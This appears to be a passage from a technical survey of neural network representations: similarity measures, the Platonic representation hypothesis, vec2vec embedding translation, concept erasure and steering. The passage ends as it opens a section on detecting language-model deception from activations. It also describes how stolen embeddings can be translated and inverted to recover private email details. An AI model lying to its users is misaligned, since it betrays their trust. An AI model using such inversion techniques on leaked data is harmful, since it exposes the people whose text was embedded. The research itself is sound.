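None of these scores measures whether people can understand a representation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this on two ordinary image classifiers and four general-purpose vision encoders (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each model's last representation and selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of ImageNet images.

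Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the larger classifier scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. The larger classifier also beat all four encoders, which were of similar size, on how well the descriptions matched the images and how closely participants agreed. The choice of images may have favoured it, since ordinary classifiers typically learn ImageNet's categories directly.

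Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. This is a reason to be cautious about the names researchers gave DINOv2's directions in the dictionary study described earlier.

Scores on the clicking task did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.48), outlining objects (−0.54) or grouping the parts of an object (0.12). Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of task performance. Six models are too few to establish this, because a correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.81 to be significant. They even count as absent a correlation of −0.77 between the quality of the descriptions and performance at outlining objects. The data show that high task performance does not guarantee understandable features, but not whether better models tend to have less understandable ones.

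The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activity was within an image, with a correlation of 0.91 on the clicking task. The task may explain part of this correlation, since a feature that is active in one small area is easier to point to. But concentration also predicted how well the descriptions matched the images (0.99), a measure that did not depend on pointing.

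## Do different networks extract the same information?

Two encoders can have the same benchmark score without keeping the same information about their inputs. Comparing their vectors entry by entry doesn't settle the question, because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. As we saw earlier, rotating an output representation and its readout together leaves every score unchanged. The same is true of stretching and skewing. For any invertible matrix A, a network with the representation Ah and the weight vectors (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same answers as one with h and w:

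((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h

Researchers therefore compare how two networks arrange a shared set of inputs.

### Three measures of similarity

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and co-workers introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. To compare two networks, the researcher runs the same inputs through both and lists, for each network, the distance between the vectors of every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists. A rank correlation is 1 if both networks put the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest apart.

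Simon Kornblith and co-workers proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put one network's vectors into a table X and the other's into a table Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator is large when coordinates of one network vary together with coordinates of the other. The score lies between 0 and 1.

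Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two networks using only the inputs that are close together in each. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

In the toy network's early layer, the four pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Once we subtract the averages, XᵀX is the identity matrix, whose norm is √2. If a second network has a rotated copy, Y = XR, then XᵀY = R, and CKA is 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. If the second network instead triples the coordinate b, XᵀY has 1 and 3 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 1 and 9, and

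CKA = (1² + 3²) / (√2 × √(1² + 9²)) = 10/12.8 = 0.78

RSA with a rank correlation also stays at 1 under the rotation and falls to 0.87 under the stretch. Two networks that stretch different axes get even lower similarity scores. If one triples a and the other triples b, their CKA is only 18/82 = 0.22. The black cat's nearest neighbour is the black dog in the first network and the white dog in the second, and no input has the same nearest neighbour in both. But each network still carries the full 2 bits, and the stretching doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe.

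### What the scores say about information

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey et al., 2024) connects such scores to linear readouts. Suppose we give every input a random number as its label, fit a linear readout to each of two networks, and measure how well the two sets of predictions agree. Averaged over random labels, this agreement reproduces one of several popular similarity measures, depending on the penalty for large weights.

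A readout with no penalty on its weights can undo any stretching, so the resulting measure is like canonical correlation analysis, which ignores every invertible linear map. With a heavy penalty, the measure becomes linear CKA. The readout must then keep its weights small, so it relies on the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the two stretched networks above give it different information.

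CKA is therefore an average over labels, most of which interest no one. Two networks can have a high CKA and still differ on the property a researcher cares about. A low CKA doesn't show that they hold different information either. Replacing one unit with nine copies of it affects CKA exactly as tripling its activations does, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push the CKA of two equivalent networks towards zero.

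A measure that ignores all linear maps has a different problem. If the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, some linear map will usually turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out, following Kornblith and co-workers, that the measure then cannot distinguish between networks.

One could also drop geometry altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks:

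I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

All the toy networks above pass this test, but so would almost any two language models, trained or not, because each model gives every prompt its own vector. A useful comparison has to specify which differences a decoder could undo.

### When equal outputs imply equal representations

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a theorem that limits how the output representations of two models can differ. The theorem covers models whose probability for an answer y is the softmax of f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the output representation and g(y) is the weight vector for y. GPT-2, BERT and ordinary classifiers all have this form. If two such models have representations of the same length M and give the same probabilities for every input, then, under one further condition, their output representations are equal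 up to an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. Take two answers, y₁ and y₂. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x), because the softmax denominators cancel. The two models agree on this number. Now take M such pairs of answers and put the differences of weight vectors into the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. This gives

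Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ, which is the same for every input.

The further condition is that such invertible matrices exist, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has enough because it has far more tokens than dimensions. AlexNet has fewer classes than dimensions, so two AlexNets could agree on every probability and still differ in the directions that their readouts ignore. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to models that fail the condition. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

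When the theorem applies, a linear probe without a weight penalty predicts any property equally well from either model. The CKA between the two models can still be low, because A may stretch some directions more than others.

Trained models never match exactly, and the conclusion can fail when their outputs differ even slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing two models. In the first, the representations of each class form a cluster near that class's weight vector. The second has the same clusters and weight vectors, but the classes have swapped places. For every input, both models assign the highest probability to the same class and differ only in the probabilities they assign to the other classes.

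Lengthening all the weight vectors then makes both models assign nearly all their probability to their most likely output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities in place of the other's, shrinks towards zero, while the representations stay the same. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear maps of each other, stayed at or below 0.001.

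Nielsen and colleagues also found real networks whose clusters were in different places. They trained the same image classifier twice on ten classes, with an output representation of two numbers. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small. Ten classes in a plane must also lie in some order around the centre. In nine or more dimensions, they could all be equally far apart, as in neural collapse, and swapping two classes would then only rotate or reflect the representation.

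A stricter comparison of outputs does limit how much the representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely answers count too, and prove that a small enough distance guarantees similar representations. The guarantee was too loose to be informative about the image classifiers. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. Networks with similar output representations can still differ internally, as a later section discusses.

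### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Identifiability concerns models that learn the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and images and texts correspond to the shadows.

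They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one image and one caption. The encoders there learn which observations occur close together in time. The best possible encoder gives two observations a and b the inner product

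f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Because each image corresponds to exactly one caption, the co-occurrence probabilities are the same for images and for text, so both encoders learn the same inner products. As with the singular functions described earlier, the result depends on which observations occur together.

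Real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information shared by two kinds of input limits how similar their representations can become.

To test the hypothesis, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models. For each image and its caption, they compared the ten nearest images with the ten nearest captions, and they reported the highest overlap across all combinations of layers. Better language models overlapped more with vision models and also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar.

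The highest overlap between a vision model trained without text and a language model trained without images was about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. This means they shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with noise. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They then chose to compare neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

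*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, and reported that the better models had more similar representations, even when their inputs were as different as text strings and atomic coordinates.

### How much do networks converge?

The answer depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Width can raise the score because linear CKA, a similarity measure, is about d/(n + d) for two unrelated tables of random numbers with n inputs and d coordinates, which is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 coordinates. Depth can also raise it when only the highest score across many layer combinations is reported, since deeper networks have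 more combinations to choose from.

To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which image and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below τ. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

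*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) questions whether the contrast is between local and global structure, because the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap between networks' minimum spanning trees also rises with model size. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, so two networks can share this global structure even if the distances between their points differ.

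A more damaging objection is that the sample was too small. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The vision model's nearest neighbour could then be a car in the same pose, while the language model's could be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in an image encoder and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement.

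When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models stayed steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On ImageNet photographs, RSA between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, where it levelled off at 51% to 58% of the RSA between vision models. CKA, which mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, reached 83% to 92% of its level between vision models.

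Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that better language models would keep moving closer to vision models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the original trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

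These results are consistent with the finding about detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, which measures only broad categories. By this measure, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The overlap between vision and language models was even higher than that between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match images with text.

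Most of this evidence concerns hidden layers. When Herbst and colleagues compared networks layer by layer, the final layers never had the highest overlap and sometimes fell far below it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similar pattern among language models, whose CKA fell from 0.875 before they settled on an answer to 0.274 afterwards. It also found a higher CKA between untrained models than between trained ones, so a high score can occur without training. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares the differences between vectors, instead reports almost no similarity between untrained models.

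### Translating embeddings without matching texts

If two encoders arrange texts in the same way, we might be able to translate one's embeddings into the other's without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) did this with a method called vec2vec, trained on a million embeddings from each encoder, using different texts for each encoder.

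Small networks map both sets of embeddings into a shared space and from there into either encoder's space. They are trained toward several goals. Their translated vectors should be indistinguishable from genuine ones to a second set of networks, which is trained to tell the two apart. Translating a vector into the other space and back should recover the original vector, and translation should preserve the similarities between vectors. The method failed when Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two goals.

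To test a translation, they looked for the genuine embedding closest to it among 8,192 candidates. The average rank of the correct one would be about 4,096 by chance. Some of the results were:

| Translation | Texts | Cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct embedding ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
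| GTR to E5 | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether the translator finds the right text. It differs by only 0.01 between the two GTR-to-E5 rows, but the translator found the right text 84% of the time in one and 1% in the other. Some pairs of encoders also need no translator. GTE and Stella both build on BERT, and comparing GTE's unchanged vectors with Stella's identified the right match every time.

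The method is somewhat fragile. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. When translating from GTE to GTR, the method ranked the correct vector first 81% of the time with 50,000 GTE embeddings, but only 1% of the time with 10,000.

This translation is a security risk because it lets someone who steals a database of embeddings extract information about the original text without access to the encoder that produced them. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and applied an existing inversion method. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed information such as names or dates from as many as 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were much rougher than Vec2Text's.

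Translation without pairs can work only if the arrangement is irregular enough for its parts to be identified, as *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests. The toy network's four pictures form a square, which looks the same after a quarter turn, so no method could tell from the shape alone which corner is the black cat. The success of vec2vec therefore shows that these encoders share much irregular structure. This is the strongest evidence for convergence in this section, but it supports a narrower claim than the Platonic one. Jha and colleagues state their version of the hypothesis for networks with the same objective and the same type of input, and translation to and from CLIP was mostly much worse.

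### A shared world or shared training?

Networks could become similar because they model the same world, but also because they learn from similar data in similar ways. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied the overlap between two models' training data while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture fixed. More overlap led to higher CKA between the models' representations. Overlap between tasks also raised CKA, and combining the two kinds of overlap raised it most.

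This experiment is hard to run on the largest models because they all learn from the web. *Displacement Geometry* argues that shared data can't be the whole explanation, since vision and language models train on different kinds of data, but it accepts that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open problem. The two kinds of data are also less different than they seem, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and often write the text to go with the picture. If web images and web text both overrepresent weddings and holidays, two networks could form the same wrong estimate of how common these are.

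Networks that learn about the same world can still represent it differently. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), small transformers learned tasks about the positions of the same set of cities. The geometry of their representations depended on the task, and models trained on a single task varied. Training on several tasks made the models more alike. This supports the first of Huh and colleagues' three reasons for convergence, but it also means models can become alike because developers train them for the same range of uses.

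Some philosophical critics accept that the representations are similar but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that embeddings of different kinds share a structure of meaning, but that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the networks are supposed to converge to. It argues that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so a representation can't converge to it. One could reply that networks may converge on the same encoding of that distribution, as the proof for the idealised world describes.

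*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that scores based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about. The cell in the visual cortex that carried information about edges, boundaries and texture raised the same problem. If a vision model and a language model both place cats near dogs, they might be grouping animals by biology, by whether people keep them as pets, or by the rooms where people photograph them, and the overlap between the models would be the same in each case. Photographs and captions of wild cats and stray dogs would help separate these explanations.

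## Does the network use the information its representation carries?

A successful probe shows that information is available in a representation, but not that the network does anything with it. In some cases we can prove that it does nothing. ResNet-50's readout, like AlexNet's, ignores part of the penultimate layer. It turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, so at least 1,048 dimensions have no effect on any score. If W is the table of readout weights, these dimensions form W's null space, where W turns every vector into zeros, and the remaining ones form its row space. For a vector with a part in each,

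W(h_row + h_null) = W h_row

Even if a probe could identify the camera's make from h_null with perfect accuracy, deleting h_null would leave every score unchanged. The network could use the camera's make only if h_row contained it too.

The final hidden state of a language model usually has no such null space, as we saw earlier, so we need to ask how large a direction's effect is and whether that effect is related to the concept.

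### Encoding and decoding directions

Suppose a network represents photographs with two numbers, which depend on whether there is a boat (α is 1 if there is and 0 if not) and on the brightness β:

h = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1) = (α + β, β)

The encoding direction for "boat" is (1, 0), because adding a boat to the scene moves the vector by that amount. But the first number alone is a poor boat detector, since a bright photograph without a boat can have a higher value than a dark one with a boat. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly α. Its weights, (1, −1), are the decoding direction. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use a model of this kind and stress that the two directions suit different purposes, the decoding direction for telling whether a concept is present and the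 encoding direction for telling how it affects the output.

Confusing the decoding direction, (1, −1), with the direction in which a boat moves h, (1, 0), can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the readout's score is the second number, which is the brightness, boats don't affect it. But moving h by (1, −1) lowers the score by 1, so a researcher who tests the decoding direction would wrongly conclude that boats matter. If the score is instead the sum of the two numbers, α + 2β, a boat raises it by 1, but moving h by (1, −1) doesn't change it, so the same test misses a real effect. Moving h by (1, 0) gives the right answer in both cases.

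A simple estimate of the encoding direction is the average vector for photographs with boats minus the average for those without. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if both groups are equally bright on average. If the photographs with boats are brighter, the estimate tilts towards (1, 1).

### Information that training did not reward

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one set of training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. The researchers then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict tense from the sentence vectors, hidden representations that later layers turn into an answer.

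For a network that averages its vectors over the words of a sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on the past tense alone and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task that compares the first letters of two strings, and inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the representation was smaller.

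So a property can be readable even if it was useless in training. These experiments do not show whether the trained networks' answers depend on tense, because nobody changed the tense information in the vectors and checked whether the answers changed.

### Erasing a property

One way to test for use is to remove a property from the representation and see whether the output changes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

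1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which removes the directions the classifier relied on.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to the final vectors of BERT and let its readout predict words from what was left. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

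| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
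| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in earlier layers. Accuracy did fall when they hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from middle layers instead.

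Part-of-speech information mattered most for predicting words like "and" and "the". In the version with hidden words, erasing basic part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves little information of any kind. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels and retrained the readout, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information too.

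In the boat example, the first classifier finds the direction (1, −1), and INLP removes it. Only the position along (1, 1) remains, which depends on α + 2β and is still higher on average for photographs with boats. A second round therefore removes that direction too, along with the information about brightness.

### LEACE and what it guarantees

The method LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes only what it must. For a yes-or-no property, let c list the covariance of each coordinate of h with the label, let Σ be the covariance matrix of h, and let μ be its average. LEACE replaces h with

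h − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

The fraction uses a decoding direction, Σ⁻¹c, to measure how much more of the concept is in h than in the average vector. LEACE then subtracts that amount along an encoding direction, c. If half of the photographs show boats and brightness is unrelated to boats, every vector becomes (β + ½, β), which removes the information about boats and keeps the information about brightness.

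*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do better than a constant guess only if the average vectors of the classes differ. This holds for every loss that is convex in the predictor's score, including the usual loss for probes. Its method makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors that any linear map with an added constant can achieve.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. In the toy network's early layer, the cats and the dogs have the same average vector, so LEACE would change nothing, but the next layer still recovers the species exactly. The same limit applies to INLP. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender associations from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

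Groups with equal averages over a whole dataset can also differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might still be readable among nurses alone after they have erased it from biographies as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even if two groups have equal averages, a linear score can rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance.

These limits matter less at the output representation than at hidden layers, because the network computes its scores linearly from the output representation. But picking the highest score is nonlinear, so the network's final answers can still depend on the erased property.

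### The choice of eraser changes the result

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both erasers. Word accuracy, again starting from 94%, fell to:

| Property | INLP | Random removal to match INLP | LEACE | Random removal to match LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
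| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the network uses them. With LEACE, erasure did more damage than random removal for all three, but the loss for grammatical relations was only 7 percentage points, compared with 85 for INLP. The original conclusion that BERT's word predictions depend on grammar still holds, but most of the damage INLP did came from removing other information. A simpler method, which uses ordinary projection to remove the differences between class averages, gave results similar to LEACE's. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

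Removing random directions is a weak control for LEACE, because 41 random directions out of 768 carry little information about any particular property. Erasing an unrelated property that is equally easy to decode would be a stricter control.

*LEACE* also reports that erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model that writes text from left to right, raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on that information. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 11, although previous studies had found that probes read it best from earlier layers. The layer where a probe scores best may therefore not be the one where the information has the most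 influence.

### Adding a concept direction

Researchers can also add more of a concept instead of removing it. This is called steering, and it replaces the representation h with h + t·v, where v is a concept direction and t sets the strength. If the model uses the concept, its output should change accordingly.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting and adding 500 concepts in hidden layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave a zero overall. Some of the results were:

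| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
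| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steered more than twice as well. We would expect this if the probe finds a decoding direction and the difference between averages is closer to the encoding direction. Choosing sparse features for better detection did not improve steering.

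Prompting was the best way to control the model, but this is weak evidence about whether the model uses a given direction. A prompt also works by changing the model's internal states, and it may change them along that direction. A low steering score is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well, so the score can be low because steering damaged the rest of the answer.

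Sparse features may have done badly partly because of their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people give their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. They kept only features that did well on a quick test of influence over the output, so the result shows only that some features have strong and predictable effects.

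### Objections to altering representations

An altered vector may be unlike any the network normally produces. This was the problem in the earlier experiment that moved Llama's vectors in a straight line instead of along their curve.

Adding a large enough vector to h can even create an effect that never occurs in normal operation. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, h₂ − 10), where h₂ is the second number in h. If h₂ never exceeds 5 for real photographs, the unit is always off for them, but adding (0, 20) to h turns it on. The experiment would then show a strong effect for a direction that normally has no influence through this unit. Training a direction to steer, as one of the *AxBench* methods does, may make this more likely, because the training rewards any direction that produces the desired text.

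Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology. Some studies suggest that frogs hunt a cardboard cutout the same way they hunt a real worm if it looks and moves roughly like one. To conclude that frogs rely only on the features the two have in common, we have to assume that their brains don't work differently in such unnatural conditions.

Altering one concept can also damage others that are correlated with it. If photographs with boats are brighter on average, erasing boats with LEACE also removes some information about brightness, and accuracy may fall for that reason. To check for this, researchers supply the erased labels again and retrain the readout. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did this for grammatical relations, word accuracy, originally 94%, recovered to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP. Retraining with extra inputs can raise accuracy above its original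 level. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can recover even when other information is missing, if the labels help make up for it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer eraser, SPLINCE, which preserves the representation's covariance with the label of the main task.

To keep altered vectors realistic, Doumanoglou and colleagues restrict some of their changes to combinations of the encoding directions they have found. This rules out some implausible changes, but a change that combines real concepts can still be too large or produce a combination that never occurs. The researchers also compare a concept's influence with that of random directions.

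In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead start from the network's normal operation. For each image, they estimate how much each hidden unit of ResNet-50 raises or lowers the winning score. A unit's activation alone doesn't show this, because a very active unit can lower the score. They then use a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. A channel is a set of units that apply the same detector across the image.

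To check the estimates, they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most related to the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing them by their activations. Their main way of estimating contributions still involves some artificial states, because it averages the network's sensitivity over steps between a baseline and the real activations.

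At the output representation, a concept with strength α and encoding direction s adds exactly α(w_k · s) to the score for class k, so its contribution doesn't have to be estimated. The remaining difficulty is finding the right s.

### When is the word "uses" justified?

Baker and colleagues cite a standard that some neuroscientists apply before saying that a brain area represents something perceived. Manipulating the area's activity should change what the subject reports, and preventing that activity should impair the subject's ability to perceive the thing. The fusiform face area, for example, meets both conditions. Stimulating it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition but leaves other visual abilities intact.

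By the same standard, a network uses a property if erasing it changes the output more than comparable erasures do, and if changing its value changes the output in the way we would expect from the new value. For example, changing a subject from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are", not just make the prediction worse. The altered vectors should also stay close to those the network normally produces. The LEACE experiments provide good evidence that parts of speech meet the first condition, but they don't test the second because they never replace one part of speech with another.

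Any such claim applies to a particular layer and output. Phrase boundaries made no difference at BERT's last layer but did at its middle layers, so finding no effect at one layer does not show that the network never uses the property.

Evidence that a system uses a representation also doesn't settle what the representation is about. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, responds to small moving dark spots and controls the strike at prey, but they still debate what its activity represents.

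## Can honesty and deception be read from a language model's representations?

A language model can output a false statement because its information is wrong, or it can output a statement that it represents as false. The text may look the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations.

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A model that believes a common myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A lie is a failure of honesty, so detecting one requires some way to tell what the model believes.

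### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues' method for finding an honesty direction has five steps:

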